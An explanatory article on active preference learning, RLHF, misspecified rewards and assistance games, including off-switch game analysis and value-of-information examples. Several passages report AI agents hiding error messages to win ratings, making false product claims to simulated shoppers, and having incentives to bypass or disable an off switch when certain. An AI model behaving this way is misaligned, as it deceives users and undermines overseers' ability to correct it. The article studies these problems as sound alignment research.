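# Active preference learning: when an AI agent's questions to humans can correct a wrongly specified objective

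## Background: learning an objective from human feedback

Active preference learning methods let an AI system learn what a person wants by choosing which questions to ask them. The questions are often simple. A robot might show a person two short videos of its own movements and ask which is better, or a software assistant might stop halfway through a job to ask whether it may delete a file. The methods build on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where an agent (any system that acts step by step) improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. Somebody has to supply that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer can try a rough formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but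 a robot that scores well on it will often do something the designer did not want.

Learning the reward from human judgements means nobody has to write a formula for it, but the learned reward may still be wrong. The agent's questions to humans can help correct it.

### The basic terms

A robot arm might have to carry a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a person sitting nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ran simulated experiments on a task much like this one in *Asking Smarter Questions*.

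The *state* is the situation at one moment, meaning where the arm, the laptop and the person are and how far the mug tilts. An *action* is one small movement of the arm. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, real or imagined, such as all or part of one trip across the table. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

The *reward function* scores single states or actions. Merker and colleagues use a weighted sum, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features and $w$ contains a weight for each. Features are measurable aspects of the state, such as the distance to the laptop or how upright the mug is. The *return* $G$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but there is no discounting in the example below. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the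 highest expected return.

Suppose the person wants the coffee soon and the laptop dry. Their reward function subtracts 0.2 points for every step and another point for every step in which the mug is over the laptop. A detour of ten steps that stays clear of the laptop has a return of −2. The straight line takes five steps, three of them over the laptop, and has a return of −1 − 3 = −4, so the detour is better by 2 points. This function is the *true reward*, the reward function that captures what the human wants. The robot never sees it and has only evidence about it.

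### How a comparison becomes data

Researchers usually show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. The person could in principle score each trajectory instead, for example as −2 and −4, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

To learn anything from the answer, the learner needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's answers depend on the true reward. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The same assumption also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

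$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(G_1-G_2))}$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If the detour is the first trajectory, its return is higher by 2, so at $\beta = 1$ the person picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. At $\beta = 3$ the probability rises to 0.998, and at $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to pick either trajectory.

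The learner uses the formula in reverse, searching for a reward function that would have made the observed choices likely. If someone picked the detour in 88 of 100 repetitions, the learner (still assuming $\beta = 1$) would infer a gap in return of about 2 points. It could not infer the absolute returns, because adding ten points to every trajectory's return doesn't change any of the probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state the general limit that comparisons identify only differences in reward. This particular limit is harmless, since the same trajectories still rank highest.

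A more practical problem is that one answer contains little information. The person may have chosen the detour because of the laptop, or because it kept the mug further from their elbow. A learner with only this answer cannot tell which explanation is right. It could find out by showing the person another pair of trajectories that differ only in their distance from the person.

### RLHF in three steps

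Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such comparisons into behaviour. Christiano and colleagues set the pattern with simulated robots and Atari games.

1. Collect comparisons. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over a typical answer. They could pick a clip, call the two equal, or declare them impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.
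2. Fit a *reward model*, a learned estimate of the true reward. This was a neural network $\hat r$, which the researchers adjusted until the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\hat r$ in place of the true reward, gave high probability to the recorded choices. In symbols, they minimised $-\sum \log \hat P(\text{chosen clip preferred})$ over the data. They also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.
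3. Train a policy on the reward model, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treats $\hat r$ as the reward.

Three processes ran at the same time: the improving policy produced new clips, people compared some of them, and their comparisons updated the reward model. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the real reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which the researchers had no reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. On Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

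Language models use the same recipe with some changes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes a model that developers first train to follow instructions, and only then train against a reward model. The user's prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response counts as a single action, so a trajectory usually has just one step. Training also includes a penalty for drifting:

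$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the new policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that can move far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ may exploit its weaknesses. RLHF is now one part of the training that developers give a language model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

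### How the learned objective goes wrong

None of the three steps compares the reward model with the true reward, since nobody has the true reward. The policy gets better at whatever the reward model scores highly. A *misspecified objective* is one that differs from the true reward because some modelling assumption behind it is false. This can happen in at least four places.

The reward model may lack a feature that matters. If it has terms for the laptop and the table but none for the person, it will not penalize the robot for swinging hot coffee past someone's face. Merker and colleagues study a related problem, in which the model has the feature but the person who taught the robot paid little attention to it, so the teaching data give it a misleading weight.

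The learner's model of how people choose may be wrong. The standard formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the total reward within it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, think it more plausible that people also consider what they expect to happen next. Someone watching chess may favour a clip in which a player captures the opponent's queen only because the capture makes winning likely. A learner using the standard formula will then assign reward to capturing queens in itself.

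The human may see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe in *When Your AIs Deceive You* an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. If the user is too ready to take a clean log as a sign of success, an assistant that hides its error messages gets a higher rating than one that leaves them visible.

And the rating may cover too short a stretch of behaviour. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation, before they knew how the purchase would turn out. Satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, and neither did. (Language models stood in for the customers in these training runs, which makes them good evidence of how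 the mechanism works and weaker evidence of how often real shoppers would fall for it.)

In the last two cases, the person giving the rating lacks a fact that matters, but the remedies differ. The error message already exists when the user gives the rating, so somebody could show it to them. The outcome of the purchase does not exist yet, so the shopper has to wait for it or look at a simulation of it. Neither remedy would fix a wrong human model, because that mistake is in how the learner interprets the answer.

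A small error in the reward can lead to very bad behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent starts in a waiting state with reward 0, passes through a stepping stone with reward −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the waiting state for a very long time. Suppose the reward model assigns the stepping stone a reward of just $M/20$ because it leads to the goal. If the wait is long enough, staying on the stepping stone forever gives a higher average learned reward per step than completing the circuit. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst any policy can do. The example is artificial, and the result depends on the goal being hard to revisit.

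### Who chooses what the human judges

In *passive* feedback, someone other than the agent decides what the human will judge. For example, an engineer assembles pairs of responses, people label them, and the agent learns from those labels. In *active* feedback, the agent chooses what the human will judge. The motive, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that labels from people are expensive, so the agent should request them where it is most uncertain.

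The distinction between active and passive feedback is separate from the one between offline and online RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "offline RLHF" for learning from a fixed set of existing comparisons and "online RLHF" for learning that can gather more comparisons during training. Online feedback can still be passive, for instance if the system sends people random clips of the latest policy's behavior.

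Christiano and colleagues tested separately whether it helps to collect comparisons throughout training and whether it helps to select the clips people compare. Collecting comparisons throughout training clearly helped. When the researchers collected them only at the beginning, the results were poor and sometimes strange. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The benefit of selecting clips was less certain. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the data and sent people the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to use the *value of information*, which is how much the agent can expect an answer to improve the result of its later actions. Disagreement between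 models is a poor measure of that value when the disputed point makes no difference to what the agent should do.

### Showing behaviour and stopping to ask

A *query* is anything the agent asks a human to answer, whether a comparison, a question in words, or a request for approval. A *query trajectory* is a trajectory that draws informative feedback, and the term covers two different situations.

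In one, the agent shows behaviour to a human during training, as with the clips of the simulated robots. This behaviour can be deliberately bad, since a simulated clip of the mug tipping over the keyboard makes a useful question without damaging a real laptop. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, most systems instead draw their queries from whatever the policy did while trying to score well. An agent could produce trajectories specifically to ask about them, but it would then have to balance visiting states that look good against visiting states that may be bad but would teach it more about the reward.

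In the other situation, the agent is already doing its task and stops to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a robot that has to move a cup to a place it cannot observe. At any point it may ask the human which of two actions they prefer. Before asking, it considers several pairs of actions, works out how each possible answer would change its beliefs, and estimates how much the answer would increase its return. If the estimated increase for the best question exceeds a threshold, the robot asks that question. Otherwise it continues the task.

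Asking a question in the middle of a task is harder than asking for a comparison during training, because someone has to be there to answer and the cup is wherever the earlier actions left it. But the answer can prevent a mistake the agent is about to make, even if the reward model stays wrong about much else. A comparison during training improves the reward model for every later task, but it cannot help with a situation that nobody thought to include.

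In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, to argue for asking questions. The genie could have replied, "are you really sure? even food?" Van Roy points to earlier work on assistance games, models in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. But the genie has a reason to ask only if it is unsure of the wish, and asking only which shade of gold the king would like would not keep him from starving. When an agent's objective may be wrong and the agent can choose what to ask people, under what conditions does it ask the questions that matter, and when are the answers enough to correct the objective?

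## How asking or seeking approval changes the learning problem

In the basic form of RLHF, the policy learns to score well on a reward model that none of its actions can change, so asking the user a question would take time without changing the scores. Giving the agent a range of possible reward functions doesn't help by itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls the standard result that an agent unable to learn more about its reward behaves the same whether it has the whole range or only the average. In assistance games, the agent can keep learning what the human wants, because learning and acting are part of the same problem.

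### Two players, one reward

In one test case from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), a computer user clicks through folders to reach the one they want. The assistant sees the clicks but not the destination, and it can offer shortcuts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a more general version of this problem, which most later work uses. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers their reward function. In the cooperative version, the machine acts too.

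The game has two players, a human and a robot (which may be a piece of software). At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action. They then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the two actions and a parameter $\theta$ that only the human sees. For the robot that carries coffee past a laptop, $\theta$ would be the list of weights on speed, spills and so on. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$, and the human knows that distribution too.

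A robot that shares a person's reward should help them get what they want, without wanting it for itself. For example, if someone heads for the coffee machine every morning, the robot has evidence that they want coffee and should make them some.

The robot's *belief* $b$ gives a probability to each candidate $\theta$. Whenever the human does something, the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

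$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \;\propto\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)\;\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a human with parameter $\theta$ would take action $a^H$ in state $s$. This is the earlier human model extended to everything the human does, including answering a question or reaching over to move the mug.

If the human's policy is fixed and the robot has the right $\pi_H$, the robot can treat the human as part of its environment. The human's next action is then a random event whose probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\theta$ stays constant, it can count as a hidden part of the state. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts in a world it observes only in part. Fern and colleagues built the fixed policy into their definition from the start. In their formulation, the assistant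 is in one of several worlds that look identical, one for each goal the user might have, and every click gives it evidence about which world it is in.

A POMDP can be extremely hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that their version is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a fully predictable effect, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the user's behaviour reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues also studied an easier class of problems, in which a competent user accepts good suggestions and loses nothing by ignoring bad ones. In this class, a simple policy that never plans ahead does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. Its shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, so doubling the number of folders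 adds a small constant to it.

### Learning first or learning along the way

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) uses this model to compare two designs. A reward learner first learns the reward from human feedback, then acts on what it learned. An assistive agent has one policy that does both, so it can choose an action partly for what the action will reveal.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an assistant that helps someone build a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, without seeing the plan. The assistant needs to know very little about the plan to dig the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations. An assistive agent can start digging and find out about the decorations later. A strict two-stage learner has to find out which decorations the person wants before it starts, or else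 build whatever looks best on average. The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues didn't separate the two stages as strictly, but they never chose a movement in order to learn from people's reactions to it.

A single policy is harder to compute because it must account for everything the agent might come to believe as well as everything that might happen. A two-stage learner avoids this difficulty and may do just as well when the designers can foresee which preferences will matter.

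### What an answer is worth

A small example shows why an agent has an incentive to ask. A user tells an email assistant to send a contract to Alex, and the address book lists two Alexes, A and B. Based on past messages, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Sending the contract to the right Alex is worth 10, sending it to the wrong one is worth −20 because the contract is confidential, and sending nothing is worth 0. Asking a question subtracts 1 because it interrupts the user.

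If the assistant doesn't ask, its expected payoff is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ for sending the contract to A and −8 for sending it to B, so its best option is to do nothing, for 0. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, it sends the contract to the right person and gets $10 - 1 = 9$. The value of information is therefore 10, or 9 after subtracting the penalty for asking.

Suppose instead that the user reads the question carelessly and answers correctly only 80% of the time.

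- The answer is "A" with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. The assistant's belief in A rises to $0.48/0.56$, about 0.86, and sending to A is now worth about 5.7.
- The answer is "B" with probability 0.44. The belief in B rises to $0.32/0.44$, about 0.73, and sending to B is worth about 1.8.

The expected value over the two cases is 4, or 3 after subtracting the penalty for asking, so even a fairly unreliable answer is much better than none.

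With these payoffs, the assistant should send the contract only if it is more than two-thirds sure of the recipient. If the user were right 70% of the time, the answer "B" would raise the assistant's probability for B to only 0.61, so it would do nothing after "B" and send the contract after "A". Asking would still be worth 0.8 after subtracting its cost. Asking stops being worthwhile when the user is right less than about 64% of the time.

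Whether to ask also depends on the assistant's confidence. At 90% confidence in A, sending immediately is worth 7 and asking a reliable user is worth 9, so it should still ask. Above roughly 97%, the penalty for interrupting exceeds the expected loss from a mistake. A question that doesn't help identify which Alex the user meant, such as whether to attach the contract as a PDF, is worth −1 here, however unsure the assistant is about the answer. An agent with many possible questions therefore needs a rule for choosing among them.

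The assistant asks because it expects asking to get the contract to the right person more often, so it needs no separate reward for curiosity or politeness. But it must think that either recipient could plausibly be the one the user meant, and it must expect the user's answer to depend on which one that is.

### Asking for approval

The assistant could also announce that it is about to send the contract to A, and wait to see whether the user objects. *The Off-Switch Game* analyses this kind of move. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), counts it as one example of an assistance game.) The robot moves first and has three options:

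- It can act immediately, which gives the human a utility $U$ that the robot is unsure about.
- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either allows the action, for $U$, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Acting immediately stands for any way of getting around the human, including disabling the off switch.

In the email example, acting immediately on A is worth −2, as before. If the user always decides correctly, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait as the gap between waiting and the best alternative:

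$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi_H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of utility $U$. Here $\Delta = 6 - 0 = 6$. They prove that if the human allows an action exactly when $U$ is at least zero, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also do harm. The robot loses nothing by waiting, since such a human stops only harmful actions, and high confidence doesn't change that. At 99% confidence in A, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

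The result depends on a link between the human's decision and $U$. A robot that treats the off switch as a random event has no reason to wait. If the user tossed a coin, waiting would be worth −1, half of −2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

#### What a refusal reveals

That calculation assigned no penalty to waiting. If seeking approval carried the same penalty as a question, it would be worth 5 with a reliable user, compared with 9 for asking "which Alex?". The 4-point difference comes from the 40% of cases in which the user wanted B, because a refusal ends the game with nothing sent, whereas asking gets the contract to B.

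If the game went on, the refusal would be useful evidence. With a reliable user and only two candidates, a refusal of A means the intended recipient is B. But if the remaining 0.4 probability were split equally between B and a third Alex, a refusal would leave the two at 50% each. Sending the contract to either would then be worth −5, so the assistant would have to ask after all. In general, the human's decision reveals whether $U$ is above or below zero. A refusal doesn't show what the human would have preferred, or whether the problem was the recipient or the contract itself. Permission shows that the proposal is better than doing nothing, but there may be a much better option that nobody proposed.

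An advantage of seeking approval is that the user can block the particular action the agent is about to take, without having to foresee the mistake or explain it. This matters most when the agent hasn't thought of the right alternative, because a question like "which Alex, A or B?" is little help if the user means neither.

#### When the human makes mistakes

If the user makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$. That is still better than doing nothing, and stays better until the user's error rate reaches about 43%. But an assistant that is certain of A expects 10 from sending immediately and only 8 from waiting, since this user would wrongly stop it 20% of the time, so it will send without approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of $U$ has a reason to avoid waiting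 unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion for a setting where the human first communicates a preference. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore the human. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach, because the car has clear information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

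When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the balance has a neat form:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

The slope $\pi_H'$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as the action gets better, so the first term is the benefit of the human's judgement. This benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the value that would be lost if the human's corrections, which overrule the robot's best guess, came at random.

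Designers can strengthen a robot's incentive to wait by exaggerating its uncertainty about its customer's preferences, but too much exaggeration makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a simulation where the robot receives a noisy signal of those preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggeration also reduced usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for general-purpose assistants because they have many.

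The robot's incentive to defer also fades as it learns, because $\sigma^2$ shrinks. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) raises as a main objection that an agent that has learned a lot from someone will eventually stop treating them as a source of information, and will then stop deferring. Overruling a mistaken human is in that human's interest if the agent has learned the right thing, but if its beliefs are wrong, people can no longer switch it off when they need to.

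The model is also limited, as its designers acknowledge, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn what it needs elsewhere might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### When the human adapts to the robot

So far the human's policy has been fixed. People who know that a machine is learning from them may behave differently, and in the full assistance game they have a reason to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the human knows $\theta$.

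A human with $\theta = 0.49$ very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would take that as a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth about 4 more. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, although someone working alone would do that only at exactly 0.5.

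A robot that assumes people act as if it weren't there will therefore misread people who are trying to teach it. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 different reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that simply collected the most reward. The demonstrations came from a computed policy, not from people, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well ordinary people teach.

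Finding the best pair of policies also reduces to solving a POMDP. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each a rule for choosing actions. Because $\theta$ is the human's only private information, the coordinator only has to track the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general game with two partly informed partners, though it is still hard. The reduction assumes that the players can agree on a plan before they start.

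Without such an agreement, a robot that reads actions too literally can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, the shape the human wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape needs a block at the side and one on top, in either order. The human puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone building the other shape would have done so half of the time, so if its belief in the right shape was $b$, it is now $2b/(1+b)$. For $b = 0.3$, that is 0.46. The robot still considers the wrong shape more likely and completes it, as it would have if the human had put the block on top. Once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move the human makes at this stage will stop it.

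The remedy is for the robot to expect the human to choose moves that convey the goal. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown it by placing the block on top, so the robot can now infer from a block at the side that the human wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, a robot that interprets moves this way learns the goal in a single step. Asking "which shape?" would also solve the problem, if the robot had a way to ask and judged the answer worth the trouble. The remedy can mislead the robot if people don't choose their moves to convey the goal.

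#### Learning a common code

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who start with no shared code. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees what they want in that round and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The human's wants may change from round to round, but not in response to what happens in the game.

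The players have to agree on what each human action means, and the number of possible agreements is enormous. With ten possible wants and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$ pairs of policies, about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the players earned and a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

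$$\text{Regret} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

They give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so playing sixteen times as many rounds halves the average shortfall per round. If the players begin with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and sixteen times as many rounds cut the average shortfall to a quarter. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every game unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

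In this method, the human's algorithm rarely changes its strategy, which gives the assistant something stable to learn, and the assistant adapts quickly after each change. The theorem requires a human who follows an algorithm and an assistant that finds out the reward after every round. Neither condition holds for someone using an email program, so the result is better evidence that a code can emerge from repeated use than that one will emerge with an untrained user. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove basic limits on what any algorithm can achieve when the human's wants do react to earlier rounds.

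### Assistance games at a larger scale

Before 2025, researchers had tried assistance games mainly in small grid worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

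Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. During training, a model that imitated human players stood in for the human. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward depended largely on what the human did, so it was a noisy measure of how good the assistant's own choices were. Early in training, the clearest thing the assistant could learn was that placing blocks blindly loses points. As with the email assistant, doing nothing is the best policy for an agent that hasn't yet learned to use the available evidence.

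Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network uses the history of play to predict which type of block belongs in each position, which amounts to a belief about the plan. It also predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses both predictions to simulate possible futures and pick an action. The averages below are from 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training.

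| | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| With basic PPO assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, among other adjustments. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

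They then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

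The study doesn't compare assistance games with full RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to this game. The imitator corresponds only to the training stage before RLHF. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words, because its only actions were moving, placing and removing blocks. The experiment therefore supports one half of the theory, that an agent with a belief about a hidden goal can act usefully and revise the belief as it goes, but it doesn't test whether such an agent asks good questions.

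### From the model to a trained network

Rohin Shah, whose 2020 comparison favours assistance, thinks highly of the framework but doubts that it will make advanced AI safe if that AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. Training a large network is in effect a search through possible programs for one that does well on the training data. Under the assistance model, the resulting program should keep several hypotheses about what people want and narrow them down. But training checks only how a program behaves on the training inputs, where many programs do equally well, and nobody knows how to make sure the search finds one that reasons this way.

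Part of the solution is to train the assistant in settings where asking earns more reward. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to do this for language models by treating a conversation as an assistance game whose hidden parameter is a task description. One language model plays the user and reveals the task bit by bit, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. For programming, the hidden parameter could be a set of tests the code must pass. An assistant that guessed instead of asking would often fail, so training would favour asking. The Minecraft results give this some support. AssistanceZero did equally well on unseen houses when the researchers turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly, so the network itself had learned to help someone with an unknown plan.

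This doesn't fully answer the objection. The unseen houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and Shah worries about situations that training didn't cover. A network could learn to ask questions about vague requests for code without remaining generally uncertain about what the user wants. It might then fail to ask about an unfamiliar request that carries a much greater risk.

Another option is to keep the reasoning outside the network, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), where the assistant uses an explicit model of the user to calculate the value of a clarifying question. Designers can then inspect the calculation and know that the agent performs it every time. The result still depends on the model of the user, which several contributors to *Is CIRL a promising agenda* regard as the hard part of the problem. *The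 Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that when this model is incomplete, because every candidate reward function leaves out something the person cares about, a robot can keep making mistakes however long it observes that person.

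## Why an agent that maximises ratings leaves its questions unused

In an assistance game, the robot's reward is the person's true reward, whatever the person says about its work. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this is why such a robot gains nothing by deceiving people. Ordinary RLHF instead produces a *rating-maximising agent*, which much of the literature calls "naive". It treats human ratings as the goal, not as evidence about the goal. Such an agent is often able to ask questions, since a language model can write a question as easily as a statement. But the way developers collect and use ratings often means that asking lowers the agent's ratings.

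### Answers do not reach the reward model

Suppose the people who rated the email assistant couldn't tell the two Alexes apart, so the fixed reward model $\hat r$ gives 10 points for sending the contract to either one. Asking a question subtracts 1 point, so training discourages asking.

Suppose the assistant asks anyway, and the user replies that the contract is for B and must never go to A. The reply becomes part of the conversation, and a model that has learned to follow instructions will probably send the contract to B. But $\hat r$ would still give 10 points for sending it to A, and further training would still treat the two recipients as equally good. To change the training objective, someone would have to turn the reply into data and refit the reward model.

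Some questions can still be useful when the reward model is fixed. If $\hat r$ did distinguish between the two recipients, asking "which Alex?" could lead to a higher score. But the policy can never gain from asking whether $\hat r$ itself is right, because no answer changes any score. In an assistance game, the hidden parameter $\theta$ covers both the recipient and how much a leak would matter, so the agent can have a reason to ask about either.

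Updating the reward model during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because the policy still receives no reward for what the reward model learns. A robot that tried an awkward movement to find out whether people minded would just have received a low reward.

### Raters who see a single reply

Developers commonly collect preferences by showing a rater a conversation and several candidates for the assistant's next reply. The rater picks the best one without seeing how the conversation would have continued. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) see two problems with this. The rater may not know what the user wanted, and so may not recognise a wrong guess. And the benefit of a question comes in a later turn, so an attempted answer can look more helpful even if it is wrong or long-winded.

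An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Someone asks an assistant what to pack for a week in Georgia in January. They could mean the American state or the country in the Caucasus, and the assistant gives the state a probability of 0.6. The right packing list is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1.

| First reply | Rating from someone who sees only this reply (invented) | Expected true value (invented) |
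|---|---|---|
| Asks which Georgia the user means | 4 | 9 |
| Gives a packing list for the state | 7 | 6 |

The rater gives the question a 4 because it contains no packing advice, and the list a 7 because it looks sensible and complete. If these ratings replaced the returns in the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\beta = 1$, raters would choose the list in 95% of comparisons. The reward model would learn this preference, and the policy would learn to guess instead of asking. Ten times as many ratings would only measure the same preference more precisely.

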